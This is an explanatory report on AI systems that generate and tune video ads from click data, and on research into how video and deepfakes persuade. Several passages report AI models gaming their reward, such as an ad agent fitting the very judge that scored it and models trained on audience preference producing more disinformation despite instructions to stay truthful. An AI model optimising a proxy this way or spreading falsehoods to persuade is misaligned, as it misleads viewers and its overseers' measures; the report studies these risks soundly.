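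The AdProducer agent first searches the web for facts and official pictures. It then writes a storyboard for a ten-second ad, with an opening to catch attention, a demonstration of the selling point, and a final image of the product. For a gin whose selling point is its negative carbon footprint, the shots move from pea crops to copper stills, then to the carbon figure and the bottle. A ready-made video model then receives the storyboard and the reference pictures.

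An AI judge scores the resulting ads with a weighted sum:

score = 0.4 × appearance + 0.2 × text accuracy + 0.2 × selling point + 0.1 × shot design + 0.1 × aesthetics

With MiniMax's H3 making the video, the agent raised the average score from 17.3 to 51.3. Much of the improvement came from training. The same small language model with search tools but no special training reached 23.8. After it learned to imitate 3,710 worked examples from a "teacher" model, it reached 48.4. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for high scores from an AI judge, added another 2.9 points. Even then, the ads averaged only 36.5 for appearance and 40.4 for text accuracy.

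The judge behind the main score also supplied rewards during training, so the agent may have learned to make ads that this particular judge scores highly. A separate judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, still rated the agent's ads higher, at 4.70 out of 10 against 2.72 for H3 alone. Li and colleagues also asked 15 people to rate ads for eight products. Their stated intention to buy averaged 3.96 out of 5 with the agent and 2.58 without it, though they did not have to spend any money.

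### From a product page to an advertisement

Advertising platforms have built similar tools into the pages where businesses buy ads. Amazon Ads (2025) announced a chat-based agent that works in much the same order as CogenPVG. In Amazon's example, the agent asks a retailer promoting a new backpack for product pages, the intended audience and previous ads, then does research and proposes three concepts with taglines. The retailer chooses one, and the agent makes a storyboard with a script and pictures, then adds animation, voiceover and music. The retailer can ask for changes at every stage, a job that CogenPVG gives to its critics. Amazon says the process takes hours and costs nothing extra.

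Amazon's simpler Video Generator needs only a product page. It makes six videos in up to five minutes, according to Amazon Ads' *AI-powered video generation*, and the seller can then change the headline, font and logo. TikTok's version takes a few seconds. The advertiser pastes in a link to a page that shows a single product, as TikTok's *How to use Generate with AI through imported information* explains. TikTok fills these videos with licensed clips, pictures, sounds and avatars from partners such as Getty Images.

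TikTok's tools can also generate new footage. According to TikTok's *How to generate videos with Symphony Creative Studio*, the service rejects prompts that name public figures and reviews all generated content before publication. Tools that take facts from a seller's own page can still repeat an exaggerated claim in the ad.

Advertisers want many versions of an ad because they can't tell in advance which one will work. Clients who spend about $1 million a month with the advertising company AppLovin often upload about 150 new pieces of ad material a month, according to Kelly in *Generating video with just your URL*. AppLovin is developing a tool that makes videos longer than 30 seconds from a web address. Some systems, such as the one described in *AgenticGen* (2026), also use the performance of earlier material to choose a strategy for new ads.

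In June 2026, Meta announced a suite of advertising tools that needs only context and guidance from advertisers (Hale, 2026, *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*). Google's *About auto-generated video ads* describes software that can build videos from the text and pictures already in a campaign, without the advertiser requesting them. The software used to arrange this material in templates, but for one type of campaign it can now turn still pictures into ten-second clips. Advertisers cannot edit the results. In app campaigns, they can turn the feature off by uploading their own video, but if they leave it on, their reports do not show the videos Google has made.

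## How are videos tuned and tailored using audience response?

Some advertising platforms now use viewers' responses to one batch of ads to train the software that makes the next batch. The software produces several videos for one product, the platform shows them to viewers and counts the responses, and engineers adjust the model that plans the videos so that it favours whatever did well.

Meta had already tried this with text. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe AdLlama, a language model that rewrites advertisers' copy and was trained on the click-through rates of past ads. In a ten-week trial with 34,849 US advertisers, those who had AdLlama got a click-through rate of about 3.3%, compared with about 3.1% for those who had a model trained only to imitate good ads, a relative increase of 6.7%.

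ByteDance's *AgenticGen*, published in September 2026, applies the same idea to video.

### Twelve videos for each product

AgenticGen plans an ad in two stages, both run by a model that takes text, pictures and video as input. In strategy selection, the model uses the product's description, the seller's existing clips and how well those clips performed to choose from more than a dozen strategies. Some strategies edit an existing clip, for instance by changing the music. Others recombine several clips, or generate new footage that follows the storyline of a successful ad. In draft generation, the model turns the chosen strategies into exact instructions, such as the order of the clips and the wording of the captions. Seedance 2.0 and the editing program CapCut then make the video.

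If a car dealer has one good clip of a hatchback but the music is dull, strategy selection might mean deciding to replace the music and strengthen the opening. Draft generation would then mean picking the new track and writing the opening line.

An ordinary advertising platform shows each ad mainly to the people it predicts will respond, which makes it difficult to compare the results fairly. ByteDance therefore set aside some of TikTok's traffic, attached 12 generated videos to each product, and chose at random which one a viewer saw. It used a video for training only after TikTok had shown it at least 1,000 times.

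The Chinese retailer JD.com used a cheaper method, training a planning model on the click-through rates of past ads for about 70,000 products (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *CutAgent*). The model first learned to imitate the plans of the 20% of ads with the highest rates across all categories. For later training, the team then ranked ads within their own product category, which made the comparison somewhat fairer. But viewers were not assigned to the ads at random, so a high rate could still reflect a low price or a keen audience.

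### How much of the difference is luck?

Random assignment doesn't remove chance. Suppose that every video has a true click-through rate of 2%, close to the 2.21% that Huang and colleagues report for CutAgent's ads. After 1,000 impressions, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0044, or 0.44 percentage points.

Among 12 equally good videos, the highest and lowest measured click rates will differ by an average of about 3.26 standard errors, or 1.4 percentage points. The top video might get 27 clicks and the bottom one 13 by chance alone.

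Real videos differ in their true rates. If those rates had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the gap between the apparent best and worst videos would average about 1.6 points, but only about 0.3 points of it would be real. The apparent best would actually be better than the apparent worst roughly 85% of the time. Cutting the standard error to 0.1 points would take 19,600 impressions per video.

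ByteDance relied on quantity instead, collecting a million pairs of videos in a month. A single pair is weak evidence, since one video may have done better by luck. But a lucky video is as likely to have one kind of soundtrack as another, so errors of this kind tend to cancel out over many pairs.

### Turning clicks into a score

For each product, ByteDance took the video with the highest click-through rate and the one with the lowest, and used the pairs to train a reward model, which predicts which of two outputs people will respond to more. It gives each video a score r. The Bradley-Terry formula, a standard way of turning scores into odds, then gives the probability that video A beats video B:

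P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Training makes the following loss as small as possible across all pairs, where V⁺ is the video with more clicks and V⁻ the one with fewer:

L = −log σ(r(V⁺) − r(V⁻))

Suppose the model scores the winner 0.8 and the loser 0.3. The difference of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.62 and a loss of 0.47. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.38 and the loss 0.97, and training would raise the winner's score relative to the loser's. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, which suits the data because a 2% click-through rate may be poor for trainers and excellent for industrial pumps.

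On 10,000 pairs held back from training, the reward model picked the winner 60.85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ByteDance attributes the modest figure partly to information the model lacks, such as the viewer's past behaviour. Noisy labels must also lower the score, since under the assumptions above even a perfect judge would match the labels only about 85% of the time. The model scored 56.55% with the pictures alone, and adding sound gave the largest single improvement. The team noticed that ads whose cuts fell on the musical beat tended to do better.

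### Training the planner

ByteDance started with a small model trained to imitate the plans of a much larger one, then trained it further using two methods.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of plans without using the reward model. A language model gives every plan it could write a probability. DPO raises the probability of the plan behind the winning video and lowers that of the plan behind the losing one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model:

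L = −log σ( β · [ log(π(Y⁺|X) / π₀(Y⁺|X)) − log(π(Y⁻|X) / π₀(Y⁻|X)) ] )

X is the product information, and Y⁺ and Y⁻ are the winning and losing plans. π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a plan, and π₀ is the probability that the frozen copy assigns to it. The constant β, here 0.1, controls how closely the model stays to that copy. The two models are identical at the start, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.693. If training makes the winning plan 1.5 times as probable and the losing plan half as probable, the bracket becomes log 3, or about 1.10, and the loss falls to 0.640.

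The team collected 50,000 pairs for each stage. It held the drafting model fixed while varying the strategies, and held the strategies fixed while varying the drafts, so that it could tell which of the two caused a difference in results. Before DPO, the model ranked the winning plan above the losing one in 50.2% of held-out pairs, which is about chance. After DPO, it did so in 57.4%.

DPO can learn only from plans that viewers have already judged. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the current model writes new plans and gets a score for each one without waiting for viewers. For each product it writes eight, and the method compares each plan's reward R with the others in the group:

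A = (R − group average) / group standard deviation

If the eight rewards average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a plan that scores 0.8 has an advantage A of 1.5, and a plan that scores 0.4 has an advantage of −0.5. Training makes plans with positive advantages more probable and plans with negative advantages less probable. To keep the model from shifting too sharply towards one plan that happened to score well, GRPO stops rewarding a change in a plan's probability once it exceeds 20% in a single update. It also penalises the model for becoming too different from a reference version.

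For drafts, the software renders all eight videos so that reward models can score them. Strategies get a simpler score, based half on each strategy's average click-through rate across past products and half on how much the chosen strategies overlap with those that won for this product. An invalid plan scores zero at either stage.

### What the training gained

ByteDance tested the trained system on TikTok against the version that had only learned by imitation. The click-through rate rose by 2.72%, and the conversion rate, the share of clicks that led to a purchase or another action the advertiser wanted, rose by 2.63%. Advertiser value ("Advv"), the number of conversions multiplied by the advertiser's bid for each one, rose by 9.61%.

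All three figures are relative. At a base rate of 2%, a 2.72% rise brings the rate to 2.05%, or about five more clicks per 10,000 impressions. Each version would need about half a million impressions for the margin of error to be as small as that gain. TikTok could easily supply that many, but the paper gives neither the number of impressions nor a margin of error.

The rises in clicks and conversions together accounted for only 5.4% of extra value. The rest came from a shift towards conversions that advertisers bid more for. ByteDance suggests that high bidders tend to give the software better source material. Moving from TikTok's older, manually configured system to the untrained AgenticGen had already raised clicks by 3.48% and Advv by 9.83%, so reorganising the work helped about as much as learning from viewers did.

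### When clicks reward the wrong thing

A video titled "Dealers hate this trick" may get more clicks than one that states the price. A loop that counts only clicks will produce more titles like the first, even if nobody involved wants to mislead anyone. It will also favour a false claim if the claim attracts clicks and nothing else in the reward counts against it.

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, modelled content creation as a game in which creators can put effort into quality, tricks, or both. They found that quality and tricks tend to go together, and data from Twitter supported this. In their model, recommending by engagement can also leave users worse off than recommending at random. This is a theoretical possibility, and how often it happens depends on how much effort tricks take and how much users dislike them.

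El and Zou (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small language models to write text that an audience would prefer, using a language model to play 20 different people as the audience. After training, the share of one model's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.66% to as much as 4.79%, and misrepresentation in its sales pitches rose from 0.91% to as much as 1.43%, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Training to please the audience made falsehood more common in most of the tests, but disinformation in the other model's social media posts fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under one training method.

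AgenticGen uses another reward model, trained on human judgements of quality. TikTok's advertising experts wrote standards for the script, pictures, decoration and sound. Three people then compared each pair of videos, and the team kept the 10,000 pairs on which all three agreed. The resulting model matched human judgement in 69.5% of pairs held back from training, but picked the video with more clicks only 53.3% of the time. Judgements of an ad's quality therefore seem to be a poor guide to how many clicks it will get.

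For drafts, the two rewards count 60% for clicks and 40% for quality. ByteDance compared videos from different training runs with videos that the starting model made for the same products:

| Training | Preferred by the click model | Preferred by the quality model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 54.2% | 49.5% |
| DPO, then GRPO for clicks | 61.0% | 51.7% |
| DPO, then GRPO for quality | 50.8% | 60.2% |
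| DPO, then GRPO for both | 60.5% | 55.9% |

Adding the quality reward barely reduced predicted clicks. But the judges in this table also supplied the rewards, the same weakness as in the AdProducer tests. The quality standards also measure honesty only loosely. They include whether a video is consistent with the product, which should catch some misleading ads, but also how strongly it grabs attention. A false claim copied from the seller's description would probably pass.

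Even a genuine click is weak evidence of persuasion. Someone may click on a used-car ad because they were already looking for a car, while another viewer may come to think better of used cars without clicking. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they use clicks as a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a steady signal. AgenticGen's higher conversion rate suggests that its extra clicks reflected real interest. In experiments on attitudes, researchers ask viewers what they believe, but neither team did this.

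### Testing while the campaign runs

Showing every version equally often wastes impressions on the bad ones. Adaptive testing starts with equal shares, then moves traffic towards the versions that seem to be performing best. In a common method called Thompson sampling, the software calculates how likely each version is to be the best, given the responses so far, and divides the next batch of traffic in those proportions. A version with a 30% chance of being the best gets 30% of the next batch, so a promising version that got poor early responses by chance can still recover.

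*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, July 2026) describes the use of this method at Meta in two email campaigns and one push notification campaign. The study tested only text, not video. In the largest test, 5.1 million people each received one of 50 promotional emails, 10 written by people and 40 by a language model. A ranking model trained on past experiments had guided the writing. The best AI email had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human one.

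Some of that lead comes from having 40 attempts against 10, because the best of a larger group tends to be better even when the groups are equally good on average. Fewer than half of the 50 emails beat the average human one. The email that the ranking model placed first finished 43rd, and the eventual winner had been 19th on the model's list. Still, the model's top 30 included five of the six emails that beat the best human one. Lee and colleagues conclude that such a model should help choose what to test but not pick the winner.

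This is relevant to AgenticGen too, because its reward model is also not very accurate on individual cases. Testing many versions costs more with video, though perhaps not prohibitively. At CogenPVG's cost of $2.21 a video, 50 versions would cost about $110, not including impressions.

### A different video for each viewer

The systems described so far look for versions that do well on average. Personalisation tries to match the video to the person watching.

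In the best-known field experiment, Kapoor and Kumar (2025, *Frontiers*) worked with an Indian retailer of eco-friendly products and randomly assigned 21,328 of its customers to receive one of three kinds of ad on WhatsApp. The first was a video in which an AI avatar of the brand's ambassador greeted the customer by name and referred to their purchases. The second was a personalised image with text, and the third was a generic video. People wrote the messages, and the AI only produced the footage.

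Personalised videos had a click-through rate 9.4 percentage points higher than images and 6.5 points higher than generic videos, according to a research brief, MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* (2025). The paper's abstract also uses percentage points, giving a range of six to nine. Zaino, in *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?*, incorrectly reports the gains as 9.4% and 6.5%, which makes the effect look much smaller. If the images had a click-through rate of 10%, a rise of 9.4 points would take it to 19.4%, whereas a rise of 9.4% would take it only to 10.9%. Measured correctly, the effect is far larger than the gains from tuning at TikTok.

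The effect may not last, and Kapoor and Kumar themselves warn that the novelty may wear off. Each customer received only one ad, and it is startling the first time a familiar spokesperson says your name. Sending such videos to the same people every week for several months would show how much of the effect remains. The cost advantage seems more likely to last. The brief estimates an average of $13 a video for 10,000 personalised videos, including $120,000 to hire a celebrity and build the avatar, and $2.20 a video for 100,000.

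Personalising ads by age or sex had less effect. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues used language models to tailor the text of ads to women, men, young adults or older adults, then ran the ads on Meta's platforms. None of the three kinds of tailoring they tried significantly raised engagement overall, and adapting the tone for older adults lowered it. But only about 500 to 800 people saw each version, so the test could easily have missed a gain of two or three points. Age and sex also reveal much less about a customer than a purchase history does.

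Their study exposed another problem for anyone tuning ads on a live platform. Meta's comparison tool splits the audience into separate groups, but the delivery algorithm still determines who in each group sees the ad, partly based on its wording. With no targeting, 62.7% of the people who saw a version without text were men. Text written for women lowered that share to 54.4%. Text written for older adults backfired, cutting their share of the audience from 14% to 8%.

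*NextAds* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes generating a new video for each viewer at the moment the platform serves the ad. If someone swipes away early, the next ad would open faster. A series for an espresso machine might begin with a rushed weekday morning, move on to coffee at home and end with an offer. This is still mostly a proposal, though the team tested parts of it on 250 pairs of users and products for each of two tasks, using an AI judge instead of viewers. For standalone ads, the score for matching a user's interests rose from 1.52 to 5.09 out of 10. When the software had to blend the ad into another video, the score for showing the product accurately fell from 9.58 to 7.89. The team also warns that tailoring an Adidas ad to a Nike fan could put Nike-like swooshes on the shoe.

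*MAPS* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that the Chinese video platform Kuaishou has tested with real users. The software infers a user's interests, favourite styles, unspoken needs and buying habits from what they watch and like. It writes a script to match, then revises both its profile of the user and the script based on the user's response. In one part of Kuaishou's advertising business, it raised the click-through rate by 2.87% and revenue per user by 9.85% compared with another generative system. These are relative gains, about the size of AgenticGen's.

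### Would it work in politics?

The live video tests at ByteDance, JD.com and Kuaishou all concerned commercial advertising. The closest political evidence is a simulated election in which El and Zou used models to write campaign statements. After training on simulated voters' choices, one model won about 55% of contests against its earlier version, and the share of its statements containing disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. The experiment used only text and simulated voters, so it does not show that any campaign has trained a video generator on the public's responses.

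A political campaign that tried to tune its videos using audience response would struggle to measure whether they won votes. A shop can trace a sale to an ad, but ballots are secret and most voters cast one only every few years. The campaign would have to train on clicks, sign-ups or donations, which may not rise and fall with votes. Personalised political videos would also be hard for outsiders to check. Xu and colleagues raise this problem for advertising in general, since journalists and regulators have no single ad to examine when every viewer gets a different video.

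## Why might a video change a viewer's mind?

ByteDance's software learned from clicks which ads attract people, but it used no theory of why they do. Psychologists have proposed several reasons why a video might change someone's mind, most of them older than generative AI. A clip in which a familiar presenter smiles and repeats a claim could persuade for four or five of these reasons at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes.

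### Footage as a record of events

People tend to trust video because it looks like what they see in real life. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar called this mental shortcut the realism heuristic in 2008. A video of a drunk politician makes viewers feel like witnesses to a scene they would have to imagine if they read about it.

Sundar later led a test of the idea in India. *Seeing Is Believing* (2021) presented three false stories as text, audio or video. About 58% of participants believed the video, compared with 48% for audio and 33% for text, according to Mimikama's *Fake news as video*. The researchers concluded that people process video more superficially.

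But video also gives viewers more to check. In experiments with 2,215 people, *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* found that participants were better at telling real political speeches from fabricated ones when they could see and hear the speaker than when they had only a transcript.

Before generative AI, a hoaxer usually needed a real recording to edit or mislabel, or the money to stage a scene. Now a hoaxer can generate footage of an event that never happened, so believing something because it appears on video is less reliable than it used to be.

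### Ease of processing

A claim feels truer when it is easy to perceive, imagine or remember. The psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz reported in 1999 that people were more likely to believe statements printed in colours that were easy to read. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains that people notice the feeling of ease but not its source. They can therefore mistake clear print for a sound argument.

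*Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that looked for this effect using a film of an unknown presenter explaining viruses. Participants rated the film's credibility from 1 to 7 and how easy it was to process from 0 to 100.

In the first experiment, with 333 people, the team laid a faint duplicate of the picture over the original. Ease fell from 86.7 to 57.2 and credibility from 6.2 to 5.8, as the theory predicts. The second experiment, with 355 people, used an even fainter duplicate, an echo on the voice, or a one-second sound delay. None of these made the film significantly less credible than the unaltered version.

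In the third experiment, 365 people watched either the real film or a version with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice, or both. Credibility averaged 6.18 for the real film and 5.64 for the version with both. Replacing only the face or only the voice made no significant difference. The synthetic versions were about as easy to process as the original, so ease of processing cannot explain the drop.

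Suspicion is a more plausible explanation. Among viewers, 54% of those who saw the fully synthetic version thought someone had digitally altered it, compared with 14% of those who saw the real film. People who suspected alteration also tended to rate the video as less credible (a correlation of −0.40), though they may have distrusted it first and then guessed that it was fake.

Visible faults can therefore reduce a video's credibility, but a rating of 5.64 out of 7 is still high, and viewers of the synthetic versions learned as much about viruses as the other viewers did. Wegmann and colleagues collected their data in 2023 with a tool that produced faces only 256 pixels across. The loss of credibility is probably smaller for the models of late 2026, whose faults are harder to see.

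### Emotion from faces, voices and music

In the early 1990s the psychologists Elaine Hatfield, John Cacioppo and Richard Rapson described emotional contagion, in which people automatically copy the expressions and tone of those around them and begin to feel the matching emotion. Music can also set a mood. A viewer may then mistake the mood for a reaction to the product or candidate in the video.

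The evidence from AI video is indirect. CogenPVG's critics raised both emotional effect and persuasiveness, but they also improved the arguments, so the gain in persuasiveness may not have come from emotion. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) measured the neurological and other bodily responses of 24 people and found no consistent difference between their responses to deepfakes and to real videos. This is consistent with synthetic faces affecting viewers much as real ones do, but such a small sample could easily miss a difference.

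An advertiser using generated video can try the same line in a worried voice and a cheerful one without bringing back an actor, then keep the version that gets more clicks.

### Familiar and similar messengers

Robert Zajonc showed in 1968 that people come to like things by encountering them repeatedly, which he called the mere exposure effect. This gives a well-known face an advantage. Voters also infer competence from strangers' faces, and these impressions help predict election results, as *Is bad news on TV tickers good news?* recounts. The paper also retells the story that radio listeners thought Richard Nixon had won his 1960 debate with John F. Kennedy, while television viewers thought Kennedy had.

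A deepfake can use a trusted person's face without their consent. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies of how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories and behaviour. In one study, people were more likely to think a deepfake was authentic if they considered the politician in it trustworthy, and less likely if they considered the politician dangerous. In another, a higher view count made a deepfake more credible, so viewers also seem to rely on other people's apparent approval.

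Viewers may trust an invented presenter's face even though the presenter has no reputation. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports that observers in previous experiments sometimes judged synthetic faces to be trustworthy.

People also tend to like those who resemble them, and an AI avatar can match the audience's age, accent and clothes, but that doesn't mean a matching avatar would be more persuasive. The Indian retailer's personalised ads did well with a familiar ambassador, but they also used each customer's name and purchases, so the effect of the face alone is unknown.

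### Repetition

In 1977 Lynn Hasher and colleagues asked people to judge a list of statements, then asked again two and four weeks later with some new statements mixed in. Participants rated the repeated statements as more valid than the new ones, whether or not they were true. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes the experiment and calls this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process.

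*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, it estimated that repeating a statement raises its perceived truth by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, people would rate a repeated statement truer than a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Further repetition can add to the effect. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021), people saw trivia statements up to 27 times, and perceived truth kept rising.

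Most research on whether repetition makes claims seem true uses trivia, according to *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*. An experiment published in July 2025 tested images instead. People were more likely to think that an image showed something real if they had seen it before, even if AI had generated it, according to Tel Aviv University's *TAU study highlights risks of using AI in visual media*. The effect was stronger among people who were generally sceptical of the images.

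The evidence for video is weaker. NTU Singapore's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe it* (2025) reports a survey of 8,070 people in eight countries, in which those who had already seen a viral deepfake of Kim Kardashian were more likely to believe its claim. The title overstates the finding, because participants weren't randomly assigned to see the clip beforehand. Those who had seen it may have believed it because they had more credulous friends or spent more time on gossip sites.

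Seeing a fake again does not necessarily make it more believable if viewers are also told it is fake. Hashmi and colleagues had 110 people judge two sets of 40 videos twice, telling them after each judgement whether the video was real. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% on one set and from 59.5% to 68.2% on the other, mostly because participants missed fewer fakes. No group saw the videos twice without feedback, so the study cannot separate the effect of repetition from the effect of feedback.

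AI makes repetition cheaper and less tedious. A campaign can put one claim into fifty different videos. Ye and colleagues describe a theory under which these videos could still count as repetition if the meaning stays the same.

### False memories and corrected claims

According to the source-monitoring framework, which Marcia Johnson and colleagues set out in 1993, people work out where a mental image came from by judging how vivid and plausible it is, so they can mistake a vivid fake for something they witnessed. In a 2010 experiment by Kimberley Wade and colleagues, people who watched a doctored video of a fellow participant cheating were three times as likely to sign a statement that they had witnessed the cheating as people who were only told that a video existed.

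*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) tested how AI editing affects memory in 200 people. Participants looked at 24 pictures for two minutes, then played Pac-Man for two minutes. Each person then saw the pictures again in one of four versions. In two of the versions, AI had altered 12 pictures, for example by adding a military vehicle or removing signs of melting ice. Participants then answered questions about the originals.

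| Second viewing | False memories out of 12 | Correct memories out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 2.27 | 7.94 |
| AI videos of the originals | 2.84 | 6.98 |
| AI-edited pictures | 3.77 | 6.47 |
| AI videos of the edited pictures | 4.64 | 5.26 |

The last group had about twice as many false memories as the first and was more confident in them. Most of the increase came from the editing. Animating the edited pictures significantly reduced correct memories, but the paper reports no significant difference in false ones. Participants had been told they were looking at "filtered" versions, so knowing about an edit did not fully protect them. But they answered within minutes, and the study measured what they remembered, not whether they changed their opinions.

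In *Face/Off*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023) showed 436 people clips or descriptions of film remakes, including a deepfake of Will Smith in *The Matrix*. On average, 49% reported remembering a fake remake, but text descriptions worked just as well as deepfakes. The team also used a loose definition of remembering, which included anyone who said they had heard of the remake.

Software can also make a video easier to remember, though people may remember an ad without being convinced by it. In *From Seeing to Remembering* (2026), 30 people pressed a key when they noticed a repeated clip. They recognised clips from a system designed for memorability more often than clips made directly with Seedance 2.5.

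False information can go on affecting people's judgement after they learn it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In the standard experiment, described in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, researchers tell people that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused a warehouse fire, then withdraw the claim. Many people still mention the liquids when asked what caused the explosions. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* gives several possible reasons: the correction leaves a gap in the story, people may recall the claim without the correction, and repeating a claim in order to deny it makes it more familiar.

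The evidence is mixed on whether claims about people, such as those in attack ads, keep their influence after being corrected. *Did he or didn't he?* suggests that a withdrawn accusation may persist only if it fits what else people have heard about the person. The salon scenes of Jon Ossoff could meet that condition, since they played on reported campaign spending on hair and makeup. Negative claims may also keep more influence than positive ones. *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* found that corrections reduced the effects of positive and negative falsehoods equally, but the negative ones had stronger effects to begin with, so some of their effect remained.

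### The number of factual claims

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion, points to a less subtle explanation than mood or memory. Its experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared those whom a model had tried to persuade with a control group.

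Models persuaded best when told to supply facts and evidence. That instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple request to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of opinion change. Personalisation added only 0.43 points.

Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information and 78% otherwise. The false claims do not seem to have caused the increase in persuasion, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to fabricate information, it became less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. Accuracy may fall simply because a model that states more facts runs out of true ones.

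This result comes from text conversations and may not transfer to video. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants could raise objections and read at their own pace. At about 150 words a minute, a 30-second ad has room for 75 words, or perhaps five or six claims. Even if each extra claim added as much in video as in text, five more would add only 1.5 points. They could also backfire, as CogenPVG's worst version did when it emphasized evidence without making the script easier to follow.

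### Videos that nobody takes for real

A video may also influence people who know that it is fake. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, showed 802 Austrians a social media post with either a real video of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, or one of three misleading versions. On average, participants rated the deepfake as having low credibility, yet it gave them a false belief about her and lowered their opinion of her. A minority who believed the deepfake could account for these average effects, so the study does not prove that the doubters changed their minds.

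A video may change a viewer's mind by association. A viewer who repeatedly sees a candidate next to something frightening or ridiculous may come to feel the same way about the candidate. The El-Sayed ad puts him at a card table with cards celebrating 9/11, and a viewer who knows the game never took place can still feel uneasy about him. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Axios that negative emotions about a public figure can outlast the discovery that an ad is synthetic.

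Humour might work by giving people a reason to watch and share an ad they would otherwise skip. They may also be less inclined to argue with a joke, since it does not require them to believe anything. The cartoonish ads for Spencer Pratt could have benefited in both ways without deceiving anyone.

Group identity can make authenticity seem irrelevant, so that a fact-check doesn't address what people care about. In *Slopaganda*, Alfano, Klincewicz and Ebrahimi Fard quote the Republican official Amy Kremer defending a fake photograph because "it is emblematic of the trauma and pain people are living through". They also describe how the broadcaster Chris Cuomo fell for a deepfake of the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, admitted the mistake and kept pressing her about what he called "the central claim".

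### What researchers have tested with AI video

Experiments with AI video most directly support the ideas that a video can create false memories and that it can damage a politician's image. Much of the other evidence comes from studies of text, still pictures or older kinds of video.

| Mechanism | Evidence from AI video | Inferred from other media |
|---|---|---|
| Footage as a record | A deepfake caused a false belief (Weikmann and colleagues) | Greater belief in hoaxes presented as video |
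| Ease of processing | Faults lowered credibility, but ease did not explain it (Wegmann and colleagues) | Greater belief in easily readable statements |
| Emotion | Indirect: CogenPVG's ratings | Emotional contagion between people |
| Messenger | Deepfakes of trusted politicians seemed more authentic (Ching and colleagues) | Advantage of presenters who resemble the viewer |
| Repetition | A survey correlation only (NTU Singapore) | Experiments with trivia and still images |
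| Memory | More false memories after AI videos of edited pictures (Pataranutaporn and colleagues) | Continued influence of corrected claims |
| Number of claims | None from the *Science* study | Text conversations (Hackenburg and colleagues) |
| Association, humour and identity | A deepfake with low credibility harmed a politician's image (Weikmann and colleagues) | Why it did so, and any effect of humour |

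## Does AI-generated video persuade more than other media?

In most randomised experiments that present the same claim in different media, AI-generated video has been about as persuasive as filmed video, audio, pictures or text. Its clearest effect is on reputations. A fake video can lower people's opinion of a politician even when they doubt that it is real.

### Two early studies

*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) tested ordinary political videos rather than AI-generated ones. The study had 7,609 American participants and used messages drawn from 72 clips. For each message, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to watch the video, read a detailed transcript or receive neither.

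Participants were more likely to believe that an event had happened when they saw it on video, but video had only a small advantage in changing attitudes and intended behaviour. Both results can be true because a viewer can accept that a politician made a remark without caring about it. Showing participants a video instead of a transcript changed their attitudes no more than showing them a transcript instead of nothing. But the transcripts had little effect, so the additional effect of video may still have been fairly large relative to theirs.

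The second study, *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, tested deepfakes that Barari, Lucas and Munger made with industry partners and a professional actor. In autumn 2020, the researchers showed 5,724 Americans a Facebook-like feed of real stories about the Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about the candidate Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, fake audio, text or a skit by an impersonator. Others contained an ordinary attack ad or nothing extra.

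The video deceived 42% of those who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. If the six groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on the difference between any two is roughly 4 percentage points, so the results rule out a large advantage for video but not a small one. The deepfake also lowered opinions of Warren, though not significantly more than the audio, the text or the attack ad did.

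### Text and still pictures

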